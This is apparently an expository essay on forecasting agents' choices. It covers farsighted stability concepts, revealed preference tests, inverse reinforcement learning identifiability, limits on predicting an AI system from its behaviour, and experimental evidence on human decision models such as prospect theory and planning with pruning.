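|---|---|---|---|
| D | Stays in A | Predicts that it leaves A | Allows it to stay in A |
| C | Goes to B, and the second agent moves on to C | Predicts that it leaves A | Allows it to stay in A |

Each concept gives the same answer in both rows, because neither requires the second agent to choose the better of its two moves. The players may also hold expectations that can't all be true. In another example, two players in different states can each move to the same crossroads, from which a third player picks one of two exits. The first player gains only from one exit and the second only from the other. Under the farsighted stable set, either player would move to the crossroads if given the chance, each expecting the exit it gains from. Dutta and Vohra therefore require all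 players to share one expectation about what will happen from each state, and every mover to choose a move it can't improve on. This seems right for players who know each other well. Strangers may have conflicting expectations, in which case we need to know what each one expects.

### Moving together

The farmers' prospects improve if they can also move jointly. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that both farsighted concepts select mutual cooperation and mutual defection if only one player can move at a time, but only mutual cooperation if the two can also switch together. Mutual high pumping no longer lasts, because both farmers gain by cutting back at the same time. Mutual low pumping lasts because, if farmer 1 cheats, farmer 2 can respond by pumping high, and both then have a reason to return to low pumping together.

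The farmers' agreement doesn't have to be binding, unlike the committee's agreement about the coin toss. But the argument assumes that each farmer sees what the other does and cares only about the final state. A farmer who could make a large profit while the other was responding might cheat anyway.

The prediction is also less precise if the players can cooperate to different degrees. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If each cooperates with probability one-half, each expects 2.5. Suzuki and Muto show that once players can choose such probabilities, the largest consistent set contains every combination that gives both players at least 1, even if they can move jointly, so it rules out very little. With joint moves, the farsighted stable sets contain only outcomes that can't be improved for one player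 without harming the other, but there are many such outcomes.

Any theory of joint moves also has to specify what a group can do. Ray and Vohra (2015) write in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that Harsanyi let a group that rejected an arrangement dictate what everyone outside the group would receive. Real groups rarely have this power, and Ray and Vohra's version removes it. The two versions can give very different predictions from the same preferences because they allow different transitions.

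### Predictions and observed play

Madani and Hipel report that the tests with foresight have reliably predicted how several historical water and environmental disputes ended. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Hipel helped develop the graph model, and knowing how a dispute ended may influence how an analyst writes down the players' rankings. A test that accepts many states is also more likely to accept the actual outcome. General metarationality, for instance, accepts two of the four states in the prisoner's dilemma.

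They also suggest that a state is more likely to be the final outcome if it passes several tests. But the tests aren't independent, since a Nash equilibrium passes all four basic ones. Ranking states by the number of tests they pass would make mutual defection the most likely outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, even among players who look ahead.

There is good evidence that neither extreme describes people well. Madani and Hipel cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found in laboratory and field studies that people sharing a common resource don't always follow Nash strategies, and that working backwards from the last move doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

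Economists have tested foresight more directly by having volunteers form networks. The usual one-step prediction is that a network will last if nobody gains by cutting a link and no two unconnected people would both gain by adding one. *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016) compared this with the prediction for perfectly farsighted players and found evidence against both. Networks that were stable by either standard did not emerge when people who looked only a little way ahead had a reason to change them. A 2011 version of the paper, *Myopic or Farsighted*, had concluded that the results supported farsighted stability, but the 2016 article supersedes it. For forecasting, this suggests checking whether players who look two or three moves ahead would change a state, even if it is stable for players who look one move ahead and for players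 with unlimited foresight.

A second experiment gave more support to the one-step prediction. In *Myopic and Farsighted Stability in Network Formation Games*, Teteryatnikova and Tremewan had groups of three form and change links while earning a continuing stream of payoffs. The one-step concepts precisely identified the most stable networks but missed some others that also lasted. Farsighted concepts could explain these, especially the concepts that assume pessimistic players. The stream of payoffs may help explain why the one-step concepts predicted so well. Players lost money for as long as they stayed in a worse network, whereas the standard farsighted concepts count only the final state.

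## Inferring preferences from behaviour and predicting new behaviour

In the network experiments, the researchers set the payoffs, so they knew how volunteers who cared only about money would rank the outcomes. Outside the laboratory, we usually have to infer an agent's ranking from what it has done. Several rankings may fit the same behavior but lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next.

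### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what an agent chose when it could have chosen otherwise. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, hoping to base the theory of consumers on their purchases without making claims about their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she then never buy the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

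The weak axiom can miss loops. An agent that picks B over A, C over B and A over C hasn't reversed a preference, because it has faced each pair only once. The generalized axiom also covers chains of choices. If a chain of purchases reveals that a shopper finds X at least as good as Y, she violates the axiom if she ever buys Y when X would have cost less.

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. A shopper spends $12 each day, buying 2 apples and 5 loaves on Monday, then 5 apples and 2 loaves on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $9, so she violates both axioms.

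Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when it fits some utility function that increases with the amount of goods. To check this, we look for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day such that, for any two days i and j,

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at day i's prices − amount spent on day i)

For this shopper, both brackets equal −3, so each basket would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. Suppose instead she buys 8 apples and 2 loaves on Monday, then 2 apples and 8 loaves on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $18 on the other day, so both brackets equal 6. If both λs are 1, utilities of 5 for Monday's basket and 0 for Tuesday's satisfy the inequalities, but so do 0 and 5. She passes the test, but we still don't know which basket she would take if she were offered either one for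 free.

Revealed preference can still rule out some future choices. If she buys 2 apples and 5 loaves on Monday, she can't buy fewer than 4 loaves on Tuesday without violating the axiom. This excludes a third of the ways she could spend her $12, but we can't predict which of the others she will choose.

### Could a random chooser pass?

Passing such a test means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating shoppers who choose at random and counting how many fail. Suppose a random shopper is equally likely to buy any quantity from 0 to 12 of apples on Monday and of loaves on Tuesday, and spends the rest of her $12 each day on the other good. She fails only if she buys fewer than 4 apples on Monday and fewer than 4 loaves on Tuesday. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so about 89% of random shoppers pass. If prices were the same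 on both days and only her budget changed, she could not fail as long as she spent all of it.

Asking more questions makes a test more demanding. With our three states, an agent that picks at random from each of the three pairs will pass three times out of four, because six of the eight possible patterns of choices fit a strict ranking. If we also ask it to choose from all three states at once, there are 24 possible patterns but still only six that fit, so it passes one time in four. If we ask all four questions twice, its chance of passing falls to about 1%.

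### Does a preference explain a choice or summarize it?

Economists who follow Samuelson often treat a preference as only a summary of choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that it is a mental state, an overall comparison of alternatives that causes choices in combination with the agent's beliefs. Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he took poison because he believed she was dead. If his choice defined his preference, we would have to say that he preferred death to a life with her. People can also have preferences between outcomes they never get to choose between. A farmer who pumps at the low rate for fear of retaliation may prefer to be the only one pumping at the high rate, but he never gets to choose that outcome.

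The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies that false beliefs only require us to describe the options as the agent sees them. Romeo thought he was choosing between dying and living without Juliet. If we describe his options this way, his preference can still be a summary of his choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mental reading by comparing preferences to electrons. Nobody observes electrons directly, but physicists accept that they exist because the best theories of what they do observe require them.

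Both readings predict that Romeo would do the same again if he saw his options the same way. If a messenger told him that Juliet was alive, the mental reading would let us keep his ranking, update the belief we attribute to him and predict that he would elope. Thoma's version can give the same prediction, but only if his other choices reveal that he prefers eloping to dying. The mental reading seems more useful for forecasting because we can also use other evidence, such as what Romeo says about Juliet, although that evidence can be misleading too.

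### Three reasons to stay in A

Suppose that we watch an agent stay in A when it could move to B and from there to C. It may rank A first. It may rank C first but be too impatient for the detour. Or it may be patient and rank C first, but not know that B leads to C. We can distinguish these explanations by changing what the agent knows or can do:

| Why it stays in A | After it learns that B leads to C | If it can move directly from A to C, and knows it |
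|---|---|---|
| It ranks A first | Stays | Stays |
| It is too impatient | Stays | Goes to C |
| It doesn't know the route | Goes to B, then C | Goes to C |

A one-step improver that ranks C first would act like the impatient agent in both tests. We could distinguish them by making C more attractive. With utilities of 0 for B and 1 for A, and a discount factor of 0.2, the impatient agent takes the detour once C is worth more than 5, while the one-step improver still stays in A.

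### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for rewards that would explain an agent's behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

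(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore means the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then going back to its policy.

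Suppose an agent's policy is to stay in A, move from B to C, and stay in C. If γ is 0.9 and B has a reward of 0, this policy is optimal whenever C's reward isn't negative and A's reward is at least 0.9 times C's. If A has a reward of 1, C's reward can be anywhere from 0 to about 1.11. So even if we know the agent's discount factor and that it plans perfectly, we can't tell whether it prefers A or C. If the agent could move directly from A to C, it would do so if C's reward were 1.1 but stay in A if it were 0.5.

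Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy look best compared with the alternatives. If we have only seen the agent stay in A, this rule favors a low reward for C, and so predicts that the agent would ignore a direct route to C. But the agent's behavior fits a high reward for C just as well.

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about an agent's rewards that we can remove from ambiguity that we can't. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in scale and zero point, so we don't need to know which set is right to predict what the agent will do. A reward function that gives every state the same reward also fits any behaviour, however many environments we observe, because an indifferent agent might do anything. But we can distinguish the other candidates by watching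 the agent in well-chosen environments.

### The same demonstrations, different predictions

An agent's attitude to risk can be just as hard to infer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume we know the rewards and transitions but not the utility the agent attaches to each total reward. They prove that two utility functions can fit the same behavior in one environment but share no optimal policy once the transitions change.

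The two agents we have compared illustrate this. Suppose a failed attempt to reach C leaves the agent stuck in B. The first agent leaves A only if p, the probability of success, is above 1/3, and the second only if it is above 5/6. If p is 0.2, both stay in A and we can't tell them apart, but if p rises to 0.5, only the first leaves.

We can find an agent's threshold by repeating this with different values of p. If it leaves at 1/2, stays at 1/4, leaves at 3/8 and stays at 5/16, its threshold is between 5/16 and 3/8. Testing the midpoint each time halves the remaining range, so ten trials would narrow it to less than a thousandth wide. Amin and Singh prove a similar result for reward functions, where the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically if the observer can choose any transitions.

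Lazzati and Metelli also prove that we could identify the utility function exactly if we knew every deterministic optimal policy for every possible combination of transitions and rewards. They assume at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody can observe an agent under every such combination, but the result shows that observing it in a variety of situations helps where watching it in the same situation for longer does not.

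Randomness in an agent's choices can also help reveal its preferences. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are. Even for these agents, observing behavior in a single environment can't distinguish the true rewards from the same rewards with potential-based bonuses added. But bonuses that leave behavior unchanged at one discount factor generally change it at another. The paper shows that observing the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

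These methods require the right model of how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to A, 0 to B and 3 to C, and stays in A because its discount factor is 0.2. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that C is worth at most 1.11. The observer will then predict that the agent won't swap A for a gamble between C and B unless the probability of C is at least 0.9. The agent's actual threshold is 1/3.

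Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behavior will be perfectly accurate, so we need to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred rewards. Most models assume, for example, that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are neutral about risk. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people what they would do in a small decision problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much money they had already collected, which a model based only on the current state can't represent. The participants were members of the researchers' lab, so we can't conclude much about how common such behavior is, but the result shows that the problem can arise even in a simple task.

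### Preferences and mistakes

Without further assumptions, we can't infer both the agent's rewards and its way of planning from its behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planning method, which turns any reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planning method produces that policy from that reward function. For example, an agent that stays in A may rank A first and plan perfectly, or rank A last and always choose the worst option.

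It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but three very simple ones fit any policy:

- The agent is indifferent between all outcomes, and its planning method produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each action in the observed policy and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is close to Shah's construction.
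- The agent gets −1 for each action in the observed policy and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. If a program describes a reward function and planning method that fit the agent's behaviour, a few extra instructions can apply the planning method to the rewards to get the policy, then turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. In any reasonable programming language, these explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planning method reverse it back, also adds very little length. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent loves an outcome or hates it.

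They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is not a proof.

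The result matters more to someone who wants to help the agent than to a forecaster. A helper who mistakes the agent's worst outcome for its best could do great harm. But an agent that always picks the option it ranks lowest makes the same choices as one with the opposite ranking that always picks the option it ranks highest, in new environments as well as old ones, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which it is. The three simple explanations are less useful for prediction, because they only restate the policy we have already seen. Other ambiguities do affect forecasts, such as whether the agent likes A or is too impatient to leave it.

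Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer preferences, we need assumptions about what agents are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that we can't get these from behavior alone. Revealed preference theory assumes that people choose what they rank highest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption often acceptable, but point out that someone who fails at an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

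### When we know the goal but not the beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider the reverse problem, where an observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximize but not its world model (its beliefs about causes and effects). The observer wants to use the system's past decisions and their results to predict what it will do in a new environment.

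The system is assumed to be grounded in its original environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the true probabilities. This is reasonable if the system learned by trying every decision many times. The system is weakly predictable in a new environment if we can rule out at least one decision because another is better under every world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if we can rule out all decisions but one.

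In their main example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximize the share of patients who recover. A blood-pressure reading, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart:

| Type | Reading | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
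| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of these patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Now suppose it has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's reading at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match the table. Under one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of these new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. The system would choose different treatments under the two models, even though its goal and everything it has observed are the same.

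Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when an intervention fixes some variable. If the system has no other information about each patient, we can rule out treatment e when some treatment d satisfies

P_d(recovery and reading 1) − P_e(recovery and reading 1) − [1 − P_e(reading 1)] > 0

All these probabilities come from the original environment. The first two terms compare the treatments among patients whose reading was already 1. The second drug doesn't change their reading, so their recovery rates under each treatment are already known. The term in brackets is the share of patients whose reading was 0. In the worst case for d, all of them would recover with e and none with d once their reading is 1.

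In the example, types 1 and 4 already have a reading of 1. Treatment 1 cures both and treatment 0 cures only type 4, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. The other 60% of patients could reduce this advantage to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 or raise it to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the lowest possible advantage for treatment 0 is −0.8. Neither treatment's lowest possible advantage is above zero, so we can't rule out either treatment.

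The result would be different if the new environment were more like the old one. Suppose that 90% of the original patients had a reading of 1. Suppose also that 60% of all the original patients had this reading and recovered under treatment 1, and 40% did under treatment 0. The lowest possible advantage for treatment 1 would then be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. This would rule out treatment 0, and with only two treatments, we would know that the system would choose treatment 1.

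Bellot and colleagues also work through the original example under weaker assumptions. In the table, a lower bound above zero would rule out the other treatment.

| Situation | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes every reading at 1, and the system is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
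| The same as the first row, but the system pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but 90% of new patients have a reading of 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The system knows that something affecting the readings has changed, but nothing more | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that we can learn nothing from the observations. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is always −1 when the change is completely unspecified, however much we have observed. A system grounded in several relevant environments is easier to predict, because fewer world models fit the observations. Knowing which causes are at work can also help by ruling out world models.

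These limits are worst-case, so they allow for world models that almost nobody would find plausible. A forecaster who thinks some of these models are more likely than others can often make a better guess, but the guess depends on that judgment as well as on the system's behavior. However, the basic theorem assumes that we know the system's goal exactly. In practice, we are often unsure about both its goal and its beliefs, which leaves even more possibilities.

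### When a prediction carries over

We can predict an agent's next move with confidence when every remaining explanation of its past behavior leads to the same move, even if we don't know which explanation is true. For example, suppose an agent has been staying in A, and the passage from A to B closes and no other opens. The agent will remain in A whether it likes A best, is impatient or doesn't know the route to C.

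A new choice is easiest to predict when the agent has already compared the alternatives, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If it has picked C over A and A over B, we can predict that it will pick C over B, provided that it understands its options and its preferences are transitive and haven't changed.

When the transitions change, we need more information to predict what the agent will do. If we know how it plans and what it believes, we can use its behaviour in varied environments to narrow down its rewards or utilities until all the remaining candidates imply the same behaviour in the new case. If we know its goal but not its beliefs, we need to know what has changed, and we must already have observed the agent under most of the relevant conditions. In both cases, the agent must also keep the same goal and way of choosing. A naive agent and a resolute one may behave identically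 until the first temptation, so we can't tell from a record without temptations which of them will keep to its plan.

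## How well preference models predict people

In an experiment, researchers can control much of what a forecaster normally has to guess. They can tell people the odds, teach them which actions lead to which outcomes, and pay them based on their results. If people still don't act as a preference model predicts, there are fewer possible explanations for the mismatch.

### Consistency in a large population

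*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested whether 1,182 adults, from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, chose as if they had any ranking at all. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times online. The rate at which they could trade points between the accounts varied, so the task was like shopping for two goods at changing prices. At the end, a computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid €0.25 for every point in one of its two accounts, each equally likely to be used.

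The researchers checked the choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A single slip is enough to violate it, so they also scored how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove every violation. The shopper who spent $12 on each of two baskets, when the other basket would have cost $9, would score 0.75, because her choices no longer conflict if we cut both budgets to 75% of their size. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 choices each, which is a harder test.

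Young people, people with more education and people with higher incomes were more consistent. The largest gap was 5.1 percentage points, between young and old. Among 517 households, those where the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjustment for income, education and family structure. The test may therefore measure a skill that people also use outside experiments, though a correlation can't prove that.

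A person can score high and still choose badly. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, but someone who always put every point in the first would score a perfect 1, even when the second offered more points. Equal odds also mean that 20 points in the first account and 50 in the second is the same gamble as 50 and 20. Choi and colleagues therefore added the mirror image of each choice to the data and scored everyone again, and the average fell to 0.733. Extra observations can only lower a score, but the size of the drop suggests that many people treated equivalent gambles differently.

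Participants knew the odds and had no later decisions to plan for, so false beliefs about the odds or a lack of foresight can't explain violations. Inconsistent preferences are harder to distinguish from miscalculation. Conversely, a participant who finds the task confusing may adopt a simple rule and look perfectly consistent. The design also doesn't test the independence axiom, because the odds were always even.

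### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

Even perfectly consistent people can be hard to predict, because their preferences can follow any ranking. To judge a model's predictions, we need to know how good predictions could be. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) measured this with data from 179 students in Zurich. Each student considered 50 gambles with two possible results and reported the certain amount of money they considered just as good as each gamble. Half the gambles involved gains and half involved losses. The students gave 8,906 answers in total.

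A model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive rule that it delivers:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive rule predicted that everyone would value a gamble at its average payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each participant's answer using the average answer other participants gave to the same gamble. They measured all errors on answers they had not used for fitting.

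The model they tested was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It treats gains and losses differently and replaces probabilities with decision weights. Suppose our agent, with utilities of 0 for B, 1 for A and 3 for C, gives a one-in-four chance of C a weight of 0.35. It then values the gamble between C and B at 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, which is more than the utility of A, so it swaps A for the gamble. An agent that used the true probability would swap only if the chance of C were above 1/3.

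| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble's average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| The average answer to that gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

The theory predicts answers almost as well as is possible from the prizes and odds alone, but its predictions for individuals are still poor. If we take square roots, its typical error is about 8.3 units of money, compared with 8.1 for the best possible prediction from that information and 10.2 for the naive rule. People give different answers to the same gamble, so much better predictions require information about the individual, such as their answers to other gambles.

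Expected utility seems to have done much worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), put its completeness at 11%. That number may be unreliable, because the formula compared a gamble's expected utility directly with a sum of money, without first converting the utility back into money. The later version corrects the formula for prospect theory but doesn't give a new score for expected utility. It reports that prospect theory's completeness hardly changes when risk-averse versions of expected utility replace the naive rule, which suggests that they predict little better than that rule. Both versions of the paper fit one set of parameters to everyone, so these results don't show how well expected utility would work with a separate utility curve for each person.

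A flexible enough model can fit almost any data, so high completeness is evidence for a model only if it would have fit some other data badly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2023), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured flexibility by fitting models to artificial data and found that some models with only a few parameters are very flexible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter score that uses all of a theory's predictions, weighted by how plausible the theory makes them, rather than just those of its best-fitting version. A theory scores lower if it also allows many versions that fit badly.

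Direct evidence also counts against cumulative prospect theory's claim that the weight people give a prize depends partly on how it ranks among the gamble's other prizes. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that changes in rank altered people's relative weights by no more than about 3%, while standard versions of the theory, fitted to the same people, implied changes of 20% to 40%. So a model can predict people's choices in simple gambles almost as well as possible and still be wrong about the reasons for them, and the error may show up only in a different kind of gamble.

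A model's accuracy also depends on the cases used to test it. Fudenberg and colleagues also predicted people's first moves in two-player games with three actions each. Their model assumes that some players choose at random and that others choose the best response to players who reason fewer steps ahead than they do. In games without an obviously inferior action, the model predicted the wrong move 49% of the time, when the best achievable rate was 41%, for a completeness of 68%. In games where one action was far better than the others against a random opponent, the model was wrong 28% of the time, when the best achievable rate was 27%, for a completeness of 97%.

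### Larger datasets and fewer assumptions

With more data, researchers can let a program search for patterns in people's decisions instead of choosing a theory first. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes the data for a 2018 forecasting contest, in which 926 people made 694,500 decisions on 270 pairs of options. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), fairly generic machine learning models beat psychological theories in a contest with only 210 pairs for training.

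*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. Joshua Peterson and colleagues used it in 2021 to look for new theories of choice. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, includes a sample question about choosing between two machines. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and costs the player $1 otherwise, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. A pays $24.65 on average and B pays $21.10, so someone who picks B gives up an average of $3.55 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $1.

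These choices measure more than attitudes to risk. Each participant saw the results of their choices in 16 of their 20 problems. Someone who has just lost $1 on machine A may avoid it because of that loss rather than the stated odds.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applied a program that searches for short formulas to 8,931 of the problems. The program wasn't given either theory, but it found expected utility among its simpler formulas and prospect theory among its more complex ones. The most accurate formula, which was more complex still, treats prizes and odds much as prospect theory does but then emphasizes the advantage each gamble has over the other. If a gamble's appeal does depend on what people compare it with, we can't always predict choices by giving each gamble one fixed number.

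Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, dropped explicit preferences. They trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than established psychological models did.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts people's behavior well but deny that it models thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same answers by different processes, so matching people's answers doesn't show that Centaur reaches them the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, because a system like it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people.

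Judging a model only by its predictions is reasonable for choices like those in its training data. But if Centaur's prediction fails after a route closes, we can't tell whether to correct the ranking, the beliefs or the planning method, because Centaur doesn't provide them separately. A preference model that fits slightly worse may be more useful for finding the error.

### When the best route goes backwards

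Psychologists have long used river-crossing puzzles to study whether people will accept a worse state on the way to a better one, which a single gamble can't test. In one puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and someone has to row it back each time. Orcs may not outnumber hobbits on any bank where there are hobbits. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. After the fifth, four travelers are across, and the next step is to send one hobbit and one orc back, leaving only two across. John Thomas reported in 1974 that solvers were slow and often made mistakes at this point.

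Everyone agrees on the goal in this puzzle, so different rankings can't explain why people stall. They may stall because they judge each move by how many travelers are across, as a one-step improver would, and this step requires taking two back. They may also have trouble finding a legal move. Every other return trip in the solution carries one traveler, but here a trip with only one would leave hobbits outnumbered. The only legal alternative to the correct move is to take back the two passengers who just crossed.

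*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports a cleaner test with 46 volunteers. The volunteers moved through a network of six states, shown as boxes on a screen, by pressing one of two buttons, each of which led from the current state to a fixed next one. They first practiced reaching target states until they succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, so they knew the map. They then learned that each move won or lost money, and had to earn as much as they could in a sequence of two to eight moves.

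Each move won 140 pence, won 20 or lost 20, apart from a few with a large loss. That loss was 70 pence for 15 people, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15. From one state with three moves left, people could take the large loss, then lose 20 pence, then win 140. Their best alternative avoided the large loss but lost 20 pence in total.

| Large loss | Total if they go through it | Total if they avoid it |
|---|---|---|
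| 140 | −20 | −20 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 |
| 70 | 50 | −20 |

People could accept a loss of 70 to reach the gain of 140 that followed it when only three moves remained, but they tended to avoid the loss, and so missed the gain, when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

Huys and colleagues explain this by "pruning". In their model, a person imagines a sequence step by step and may stop at any point, counting everything after that point as zero. The person values moves as a planner does, except that the probability of continuing to think replaces the discount factor. If that probability is the same everywhere, we can't tell short lookahead from impatience. The researchers claim that people stop more often right after imagining a large loss.

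Suppose someone keeps thinking ahead with probability 0.8 after an ordinary move and 0.4 after a large loss. They then value the route through the loss of 70 at −70 + 0.4 × (−20 + 0.8 × 140) = −33.2. If the probability were always 0.8, they would value it at 3.6. If the payoffs on the other route are −20, 20 and −20, they value that route at −16.8 in both cases. Stopping more often after a large loss therefore reverses their choice, even though they know the map and want money just as much in both cases.

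A model without pruning, in which people consider every sequence to the end, favored the actual move in 77% of choices. The best model, which included pruning, did so in 91%. These rates come from the same choices used to fit the models, so they don't show how well either model would predict new ones. But a comparison that penalized extra parameters still favored pruning. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

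Loss aversion is the obvious alternative to pruning as an explanation. If someone feels a loss of 100 as if it were 240, they will avoid it even after considering the whole sequence. Huys and colleagues fitted models in which each payoff had its own subjective size, and estimated that people weighted the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain. Pruning still improved the fit, while adding loss aversion to the best model didn't help. This is good evidence that loss aversion doesn't fully explain the behavior, although it depends on the form of the models rather than on direct observation of people's thinking.

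The best model also had to include an influence unrelated to losses further ahead. In one state, people could either gain 20 or lose 20, but the losing move led to a state where they could then gain 140. With at least two moves left, people rightly took the loss about 90% of the time. With one move left, they still took it about 40% of the time, although they could no longer reach the 140. Nobody prefers losing 20 to gaining 20, and the decision required no lookahead. People seem to have been drawn to a state that had usually been valuable, even when they had no moves left to make from it.

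### Short lookahead as a saving

Failing to look ahead can be rational, because thinking takes time and effort. Two buttons allow eight sequences of three moves but 256 sequences of eight. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call behavior resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited thought. A resource-rational planner thinks further only if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the extra time and effort.

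Suppose an agent is in state A, which has a utility of 1, and doesn't know whether state B leads to state C, which has a utility of 3. If the route exists, finding it would raise the agent's final utility by 2. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the route exists, its expected gain from looking for it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, before subtracting any utility lost by thinking. An agent that loses 0.3 by thinking should stay in A, and one that loses 0.1 should look for the route, even though both rank the states the same way and may both know how to plan.

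Pruning after a large loss makes some sense on this view, because a sequence that starts with a large loss needs a large gain later to make up for it and so is less often the best. Someone who can't examine every sequence may do well to examine the others first. For the volunteers with a loss of 140, pruning didn't lower the best total they could reach, because there was always an equally good sequence without the loss.

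But a planner that weighed the pros and cons of pruning in each task should have pruned less when the loss was 70 or 100, because pruning then cost money. Huys and colleagues found no reliable difference in pruning between the groups. They conclude that pruning is a reflex, like an animal freezing at a sign of danger. A defender of resource rationality could answer that people carried over a habit that usually serves them well, and that working out when to drop it would itself take thought.

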